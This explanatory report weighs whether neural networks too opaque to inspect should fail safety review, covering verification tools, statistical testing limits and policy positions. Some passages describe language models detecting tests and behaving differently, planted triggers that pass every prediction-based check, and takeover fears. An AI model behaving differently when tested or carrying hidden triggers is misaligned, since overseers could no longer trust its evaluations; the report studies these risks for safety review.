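# Whether a neural network should fail safety review because it is too large and opaque to inspect

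## The argument for failing systems that cannot be inspected

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called parameters. An automatic process called training sets these numbers. Networks now read X-rays, score loan applicants, steer cars and write software. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator, a certifier, an independent auditor or the developer must carry out a safety review to decide whether people may use it, and for what.

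Some researchers and legislators hold that a network should fail review when nobody can work out why it produces its outputs, whatever the other evidence shows. Opponents reply that tests and trials can supply enough evidence without anyone understanding the mechanism, as they do for many medicines. The worry about opacity is older than today's networks. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asking in 1977 for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", so that humans would keep control.

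### What training produces

A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers *x* from the layer before it, multiplies each by a parameter *w*, adds the products and one further parameter *b*, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A single unit in a neural network does very little, but thousands or billions of them chained together can tell a cat from a dog or continue a paragraph.

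At the start of training the parameters are random. Software feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes an error, *L*. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step over very many examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word or fragment that comes next.

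Engineers design a network's layers, error measure and updating rule, and choose its training examples. They do not write the procedure that the network ends up using to tell a tumour from a shadow, and the updating rule doesn't record it. The network can learn any regularity that reduces the error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, although no engineer had written that rule. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and gives no information about what is in the patient's chest.

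Inspecting a neural network means working out what procedure it follows, well enough to explain why it gave a certain output, predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, and spot a step that would do harm. A structural engineer inspects a bridge in this sense without examining every grain of the steel. The number of parameters has little to do with whether anyone can inspect a model. A person reading one parameter per second, without sleep, would need about 33,000 years to finish a language model with 1.05 trillion of them, but would learn only a list of numbers, and a computer can get through the same file quickly. *AI models need to be 'interpretable' rather than just 'explainable'* (The Next Web, 2020) says that engineers who have every parameter of a large network still cannot precisely break down its decisions.

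### Size, opacity and secrecy

People often run these three together, and a rule against one of them will miss the others.

Size and opacity are separate properties. A small network that reads handwritten digits takes in the 784 pixels of an image, passes them to 30 units, and passes the results to 10 more, one for each digit. Someone could read all 23,860 of its parameters aloud in under seven hours and still have no idea why it takes one particular 7 for a 1. A tax authority's program of a million lines is so complex that nobody holds all of it in mind. But each line applies a rule that somebody wrote down for a reason, and an inspector can follow one taxpayer's bill from line to line.

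A neural network's size still makes inspection slower, and at some point impractical, but the more basic problem is that its parts do not correspond to anything people have names for. MIRI asks whether a logical system of 100,000 rules would be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 100,000 nodes, and leaves the question open. It also points out that a Bayesian network of a few hundred nodes may be no more readable than a large neural network if the nodes match no concept that people have.

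Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it proprietary. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and she judges from its documentation that it would be an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form for a person to follow, if the company published it. A court order could end that secrecy. Disclosure would help far less with a neural network, because the parameters of many large models are already free to download and still nobody can follow them. In this report, "opacity" means opacity caused by complexity unless secrecy is named.

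Danger is different from all of these. The digit reader is opaque and, in most uses, harmless. A three-line program that opens a dam's gates at the wrong water level can drown people, even though it is public and clear. The argument therefore needs further claims to get from "nobody can inspect this" to "this should fail".

### The four premises

1. Inspecting a system's internals reveals hazards that behavioural testing misses. (Behavioural testing judges a system by its outputs on chosen or sampled inputs.)
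2. Nobody can inspect a large neural network well enough to find those hazards.
3. Testing and other outside evidence cannot make up for the missing inspection.
4. A safer alternative is available, even if it is only the option of not deploying the system.

A case from pneumonia research shows why people believe that inspection finds problems tests miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. The low score was correct for patients who got that care, so it would have passed a test against the hospital's past records. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people in danger. Caruana's team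 preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. If such cases are rare, or if better tests would catch them, a reviewer loses little by not looking inside, and opacity is not a reason to fail a system on safety grounds. A defendant might still deserve reasons for a decision as a matter of fairness.

The claim that nobody can inspect a large network may also be false, or stop being true. Researchers are building interpretability tools, which examine a trained network's parameters and internal activity to find out what it represents and computes. If the tools worked well enough, reviewers could inspect a network like any other machine before deciding whether it passes, rather than failing it automatically. If the tools reveal only some hazards, reviewers need to know roughly what share they miss, and a clean result means little until somebody has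 measured that.

Reviewers who cannot inspect a network can still use outside evidence, such as clinical trials, monitoring after release, and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Nusser (2009), quoted in a MIRI survey, says engineers have traditionally distrusted even very accurate neural networks because nobody can feasibly prove that they perform well on all possible combinations of inputs. But if outside evidence can make up for the lack of inspection, opacity only raises the amount of evidence a developer must provide. Even a program that every reviewer understands can meet a situation that none of them anticipated. The same survey quotes John Fox, writing in 1993, to the effect that a formal proof is only as good as the designer's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

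Not deploying a network is nearly always possible, so the dispute over alternatives is about whether not deploying is safer. When a company wants to release a new chatbot, the alternative is usually last year's chatbot, which is acceptable. When a hospital wants a network to read scans, the alternative may be an overworked radiologist or a long wait. If the alternative does more harm than the network would, failing the network leads to avoidable deaths, even if the rest of the argument is true.

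It helps to write the comparison down. Refusing a system reduces expected harm only if

*H*(known) + *H*(hidden) > *H*(alternative)

where *H*(known) is the expected harm from failures that testing has already measured, *H*(hidden) is the expected harm from failures nobody has found, and *H*(alternative) is the expected harm from what people would do instead. The claims about inspection and testing all concern the hidden term. Nobody can measure it directly, which is why the two sides can agree about every test result and still disagree about the verdict. Supporters of a bar think the hidden term is large, or at least that nobody can put a ceiling on it. Opponents think that a good trial keeps it small.

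### The four versions of the criterion, and who holds them

The broadest version of the argument would fail every system that nobody can inspect, whatever its use or record. This would rule out even the small digit reader on a letter-sorting machine. This version requires all four premises to hold in every case, and the best-known critics of opaque systems do not go that far.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, comes closest to this position in practical effect, but on different grounds. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that it may be nearly impossible to understand why a learning algorithm based on a complicated neural network reached a judgement, whereas an auditor has a better chance with a decision tree. His March 2023 essay in TIME went much further and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, because he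 expected a superhumanly intelligent AI built with present methods to kill everyone. Opacity is part of that argument, since developers who cannot read a network cannot check what it is aiming at. But he said he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and kept well short of talking or planning, and such networks would be opaque too. He wanted to limit the computing power used in training, which is a proxy for capability and not a measure of how readable the result is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, describes modern AI as something that engineers grow and do not design in detail. It likewise calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, but does not ask reviewers to fail every network that nobody can read.

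Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2023 that developers should have to show, before release, that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. A developer who does not understand a system will struggle to show this, and Russell considers that the developer's problem to solve. Because the criterion is the system's behaviour, a developer who could supply strong evidence in some other way would pass.

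A narrower version of the argument, from Rudin, would bar an opaque model only where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She asks readers to "consider a possible mandate" for "certain high-stakes decisions", under which nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed at the same level. She adds that the rule will not solve every problem and that, if regulators applied it too broadly, it could drive companies out of areas where machine learning might do some good. She also offers a weaker proposal, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The practical advantage of the mandate is that a reviewer needn't settle how much hidden harm a network contains if an interpretable model performs as well. How often such a model exists is an empirical question, and Rudin says that she has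 yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a fully black box.

Later accounts make Rudin's proposal sound stricter. Kingery (2019), in *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, reports her as arguing that black boxes "must be abandoned" for high-stakes decisions, although the article also quotes her making an exception where no equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, restates the rule so that the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, reach high-stakes use. Under the original wording, someone has to produce a good interpretable model to rule out a black box, whereas the survey's rule excludes it unless its owner proves that no such model exists, which is very hard when the space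 of possible models is enormous.

Other proposals bar opaque systems from the highest-risk uses. The House of Lords select committee report *AI in the UK* (April 2018) lists the areas where witnesses thought AI needed to be highly intelligible: courts, healthcare, some financial products, autonomous vehicles and weapons. The committee accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and would often be unhelpful. But it wanted regulators in certain safety-critical fields to have the power to require more transparent forms of AI, even if those were somewhat less accurate. This goes further than Rudin's rule, which applies only when accuracy is equal.

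The House of Lords committee's other recommendation is broader. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reprints the text, in which the committee calls it "not acceptable to deploy" any AI that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks, the committee wrote, this "may mean delaying their deployment for particular uses". The restriction would therefore depend on the use and is meant to be temporary. It also requires explanation rather than inspection, which leaves open whether a post-hoc explanation would be enough. A separate method produces such an explanation after the opaque model has given its output, and the explanation may not match what the model computed. Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations are inadequate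 for this purpose, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, without anybody knowing which tenth.

The UK Government did not adopt the bar. It replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI, and that transparency was "prohibitively difficult" in some cases, including deep learning. The health department objected that the recommendation was too broad, because many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and patients could lose an important part of their care. It preferred methods that work around the black box, such as counterfactuals, which state what change to the input would have altered the result. In Rudin's example, a rejected borrower is told that $1,000 less debt would have been enough to get the loan. This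 may help the borrower, but a safety reviewer learns almost nothing from it about how the model treats everyone else.

In the United States, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems". It counted the "unreviewed or unvalidated" use of models as part of the problem and said that, at a minimum, agencies should open such systems to public auditing, testing and review. The institute's summary, *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*, defines "black box" as opaque to outside scrutiny and reports co-founder Kate Crawford as saying that an agency can disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code.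 The recommendation is therefore less strict than it first appears, because it is aimed largely at secrecy and the absence of checks. A neural network that nobody could fully follow would meet the stated minimum if outsiders had tested it thoroughly.

That minimum is already close to the mildest version, in which opacity triggers closer review but does not decide the outcome. AI Now moved further in this direction the next year. According to Route Fifty's *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (2018), it proposed impact assessments that would disclose how an algorithm works, what data it needs and who interprets its outputs, followed by continuous monitoring and outside audits. When a House of Commons committee returned to the black-box problem in 2024, it also proposed more scrutiny, in the form of stronger testing of outputs, according to UKAuthority's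 *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The mildest version needs only a weak form of the first premise, that looking inside a system sometimes catches what tests miss. If that is true, a reviewer who cannot look inside has a reason to test harder.

### The case for judging by results

Some witnesses to the House of Lords committee rejected this approach. Experts from the University of Edinburgh said regulators should license critical AI systems on the basis of standardised tests, "irrespective of the mechanism". Others thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decisions, which can be just as impenetrable. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia said people rely every day on systems too complex to understand as a whole, and cope by breaking them into parts and testing the parts.

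Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 against requiring AI systems used in medicine to be explainable. He traces the demand for explanation to fields like structural engineering, where experts know most of the relevant causes, so they can accurately explain why a bridge will stand and use that explanation to build the next one. Medicine, he argues, is mostly different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the explanations that medicine does have are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and many women underwent the operation before trials showed the theory to be false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though most begin with a plausible account of why they should work.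 A carefully tested result is therefore often more reliable than the theory behind it.

London argues that colleagues cannot inspect an experienced clinician's judgement either, since it comes out of the network in the clinician's head. With software, researchers can at least measure accuracy and improve it step by step. If a hospital chooses a simpler model that misses more disease, patients are harmed. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is indefensible unless somebody can show a benefit to patients that outweighs the loss of accuracy. He still wants regulators to confine each opaque system to the specific task for which trials have validated it. He gives the same answer to the pneumonia case, where the network predicted deaths under existing care quite well and the danger lay in using it for a different task.

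This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban opaque models from medicine outright, and later work has mostly narrowed the dispute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not extend it to every medical tool that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make a clinician and a model more accurate together. If so, Rudin's objection is weaker where a clinician makes the final decision.

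However, London's remedy depends on some features of medicine. A diagnostic network has one task, its outcome is usually measurable, patients are numerous, and mistakes affect one person at a time, so a trial can count them. A frontier model, a general-purpose system among the most capable of its time, has no single task to which a regulator could confine it. The failures that worry Yudkowsky and Russell might never appear in a trial, or might happen only once. The risk that testing misses could therefore outweigh everything it has measured, and whether anyone can put a limit on that risk without looking inside the network is partly a mathematical question.

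## What mathematics says about proving and testing large networks

Reviewers can put a limit on hidden failures without understanding how a network works, either by proving that a certain failure never happens or by testing until a high failure rate becomes implausible. For a proof, a computer analyzes the network's parameters. The proof covers even inputs that nobody would think to try, but it gets harder to produce as networks grow. Testing works on a network of any size, and the number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be.

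### How a solver proves a property

Most research on formal verification deals with networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. In these units the fixed function *f* leaves a positive sum *z* unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

Researchers call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second. In each case, the unit follows a simple linear rule. If the case for every unit were known, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, which a computer can check with decades-old methods.

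To prove a property, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and an output that should never occur, and the solver searches the range for an input that produces that output. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineer has a concrete case to study. If it rules out every input in the range, the property holds.

Take a network with one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

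*a* = ReLU(*x*)

*b* = ReLU(−*x*)

*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose the output *y* must never exceed 1.5. A quick first check tracks only the range of each unit. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1.5, so the check can't show whether *y* ever exceeds the limit. The estimate is too loose because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which no single value of *x* can cause.

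The solver then splits the first unit into its two cases:

- If *a* is active, *x* is at least 0. Then −*x* is at most 0, so *b* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *a* is inactive, *x* is at most 0. Then *a* = 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1, which sampling alone could not prove.

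Two units have four combinations of cases, but here the solver had to check only two, because fixing the first unit also fixed the second. This shortcut often helps less in larger networks. If *n* units remain undecided, the solver may have to check 2ⁿ combinations. Ten undecided units give 1,024, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The solver in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these splits. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that always finds an answer quickly, and most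 computer scientists doubt that one exists. An engineer can write a logic puzzle as a ReLU network so that the forbidden output occurs exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles. But this result concerns the worst case and does not rule out a proof for any particular network, however large.

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises whether to turn. The team proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder was far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

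### How far proof has scaled

Since 2020, research groups have entered their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every tool on the same networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Verifying the old aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Four tools also solved all 100 of a set of logic puzzles written as networks, so even problems from the worst-case family can be manageable at a modest size.

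The best tools still work much like the example above. They compute a range for each unit, using tighter estimates and fast graphics processors, and split units only where the range is too loose. The table gives results on some of the benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
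| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition, and the winner proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Each property states that small changes to certain pixels in a single photograph will not change the label the network gives it. Some properties allow changes to one pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. These proofs do not establish whether the network will label other photographs correctly. A language model with 1.05 trillion parameters would be about 7,600 times larger than VGGNet16.

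Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers use the same basic design as today's language models, which multiplies signals together and applies curved functions that do not split into two linear cases. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the questions open. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had already removed the questions for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would probably not have been caught. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify, so a reviewer may have a proof for only one of two networks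 that behave identically.

Reviewers would also have to trust the verifier, which is itself a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came second without any such errors, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require each tool to write out its proofs. If a second, simpler program checked those proofs, it would matter much less who or what had written the verifier.

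### Why "safe" has no formal statement for a language model

All of these proofs start from a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, both defined in numbers. Engineers can define these sets for a collision-avoidance system because they know at what distance and speed an intruder becomes dangerous. They have no agreed numerical definition of a safe chatbot. A rule such as "never help anyone to poison a person" does not translate into a range of numbers. A paragraph about lethal doses might help a nurse or a murderer, the harmful version can be worded in countless ways, and whether it does harm may depend on what the user asked earlier in the conversation.

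One workaround is to use a second network to check the output of the first. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for networks that generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance. No formula can pick out the pictures that show a car 20 metres away, so the benchmark adds a network that estimates the distance, and the verifier checks the estimate. A proof then shows that the two networks agree, but the pictures can still be wrong if the second network's estimates are wrong. For a chatbot, the second network would need to detect harmful advice in any wording, and it would probably be large and opaque too.

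The competition's two sentence classifiers show how researchers have approached language so far. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. An existing language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The designers build each property by generating rewordings of a sentence, converting them all, and drawing the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to show that every point in the box gets the same label. Such a proof also covers rewordings in the box that nobody has written, but many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model that did the conversion. The designers say that researchers in this area had no agreed benchmarks before theirs.

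The number of possible texts is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with length, so a verifier that uses only inputs and outputs may have to try every text to be certain. GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or word fragments), which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. Verifiers that use the parameters can check many inputs at once, as in the two-unit example, but for language they have so far covered only very small regions of the input space.

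*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trying to certify that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input shift slightly. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but its safety margin was too small to exclude wrong certificates. A larger margin removed the wrong ones and reduced the rate to 40%. Because the margin had to be tuned against known errors, these certificates are weaker than the strict proofs in the competition. They also don't show that the model's answers are safe, since a model can give dangerous advice that stays the same under small shifts.

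### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Interpretability tools might make longer proofs practical. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. In the main case, the list holds four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them and calculate its exact accuracy. This is a valid proof and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

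The researchers worked out how the networks do the task. One step gives larger numbers more weight, and another copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. In outline, a proof based on this explanation first checks how strongly each number outweighs each smaller one, then checks that the copying works. There are only 4,096 pairs of values, so the calculation is far shorter than running the networks on every list.

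The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has, because it has to assume the worst about any behaviour the explanation leaves out. The team compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, while more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. They identified the build-up of small, patternless errors as a central obstacle, because a proof that assumes the worst about all of them soon guarantees almost nothing, even though each error is harmless by itself.

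Later work has stayed at a similar scale. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. Their proof took about 30% as long as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Researchers have shown that understanding a network can help prove its accuracy, but only for networks that a computer could check by trying every input.

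Researchers have begun more modestly with actual language models, by checking the tools used to interpret them. Many of these tools train a simpler stand-in for one of the model's layers, built so that its units correspond to features people can name, and explain the model through the stand-in. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used formal verification to prove a limit on how far such a stand-in can differ from the layer it replaces. They also compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, with one type of stand-in, the overlap between the two sets fell to 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical. Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features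 after a rewording.

Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since its predicted next token changed in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff had to work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Better tools may change this, but cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no practical inspection method can always find planted faults.

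### How much a clean test record proves

Testing avoids the need for a formal model of the network. A reviewer draws *n* cases at random from real use, runs the system on them and counts failures. Suppose there are none. If the true chance of failure on each case is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, reviewers reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p* the logarithm ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

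*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a hospital tests a diagnostic network on 3,000 patients and finds no serious errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the hospital finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 3,000. Neither calculation depends on how many parameters the network has or how well the reviewer understands it.

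For many uses, a limit of one in 1,000 is good enough. For the most critical functions in an airliner, the usual requirement is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same calculation, using hours instead of separate cases, gives a limit of 3/*T* failures per hour after *T* hours without failure. To reach a limit of one in a billion, the system has to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel reduces this to about 34 years, and a single failure makes the required test longer.

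Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this kind of calculation to argue that nobody can measure such low failure rates by testing. They also rejected the popular alternative of having separate teams each write a version of the program. Three versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would all fail together only once in a billion runs if their failures were independent, but proving independence at that level would require an impossible amount of testing. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 separately written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks that learn from the same data seem even less likely to fail independently.

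Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking how likely a system is to keep working. If a reviewer starts with no strong view about the failure rate and sees *T* hours without failure, the chance that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion. A reviewer who finishes testing confident that the rate is one failure per billion hours must have been nearly that confident beforehand, based on other evidence such as the design or the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini also examined such evidence and doubted that any of it could justify so precise a claim.

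Cars face an easier target, but it is still demanding. Americans die at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Deaths would probably occur along the way even if the cars were somewhat safer than people, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Companies can collect some of this evidence only on public roads, where testing puts other people at risk.

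### When tests and use differ

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in use. Both assumptions fail easily. A reviewer may learn little more from a thousand versions of the same question than from one. Retraining also changes the system, so a long record without failures strictly applies only to the version before retraining.

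A mismatch between the mix of test cases and the mix of real cases can distort the estimated failure rate more than running too few tests. Suppose a system passes a million tests, which gives an upper limit of three failures per million. If one real case in 1,000 is of a kind never tested, the results don't show how the system handles it. In the worst case it fails every time, and the overall failure rate could be about 1,000 per million. Another million tests of the old kind would not help. Attackers make this worse because they look for the rare inputs that cause a failure.

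If a system can detect a test and behave differently, as researchers have measured in some language models, a clean record shows only how it behaves under test. Ordinary software can do this too. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed code in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Measurements on the road had already shown that emissions were higher in normal driving, and engineers who knew what to look for could find the code responsible. A reviewer can still do the equivalent of a road test on a large network, if someone can make the test look enough like normal use, but finding the responsible part of the network is much harder.

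Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this problem into a theorem. They start with a reliable model and make a copy that differs in one respect. The copy also responds to an extra input, *v*, which is zero in all the data that reviewers use for certification. If the original computes a score *s*, the copy computes

*s* + *W* × *v*

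where *W* is a large number. On the certification data the extra term vanishes, so the two models give identical outputs. They must then get the same accuracy, the same confidence scores and the same result on any other measure based on those outputs. In use, *v* might be a sensor that becomes active only in an emergency, or a trigger that an attacker has planted. When it equals 1, the copy starts making mistakes. Any method that relies only on the certification results will flag the faulty copy exactly as often as it flags the good model.

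The proposed remedy is a second certificate based on how strongly the model responds to each input, which would show that the copy is sensitive to *v* and the original is not. A model can therefore pass every check on its predictions but fail the check on its explanation. The result also holds approximately when *v* is very small in the test data but not zero. In one check, a standard measure of prediction reliability differed by less than 0.005 between the two models, while the measure of explanation quality differed by about 0.4.

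The theorem proves that such pairs can exist, but it covers only results on the certification data, and Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that the pairs are common. A tester who thought of setting *v* to 1 would see the copy fail without opening it, so looking inside is most useful when nobody knows which unusual input to try. A reviewer could easily spot an unexpected large weight in a model with a dozen inputs, but in a language model the trigger might be a combination of ordinary words, with no single number to notice. The theorem shows that some faults do not show up in the test results, but it offers little help in finding them inside a large network.

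### Certifying a failure rate from outside

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators do not need internal access if they specify exactly what they want to know. A public authority would decide what failure rate is acceptable and over what range of conditions, and the developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system stays below that rate. They object that current laws, including the EU's AI Act, require high-risk systems to be safe without specifying an acceptable failure rate, whereas their proposal would at least require someone to set one publicly.

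The testing method measures more than whether the network passes or fails each trial. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the method can estimate how often one would cross the failure threshold, even if none has done so yet. It repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

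On the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count was possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. In an experiment with typing errors in text, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points. This accuracy is impressive for ordinary failure rates, but the proposal's main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours. An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. To estimate such rare events from a bell curve, the method also has to rely on the curve's shape far beyond any data collected.

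The margin for sampling error creates another difficulty. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an average can be from the true value. With *n* images, the chance that the average is too low by more than *m* is at most

exp(−2*nm*²)

For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, *n* must be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million images per second would need roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance and that Hoeffding's formula is very conservative, but they report no measured result for the braking system. Their method may suit a regulator who would accept one failure in 1,000, but at one in a billion it has the problem Butler and Finelli described, that testing would take too long.

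They acknowledge other limits. When the system is a language model and the changes are typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it becomes invalid if conditions move outside the agreed range. They propose monitoring the system in use and switching it to a safe fallback if conditions leave that range, which would help a car that can pull over more than an aircraft in flight.

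### What size changes and what it does not

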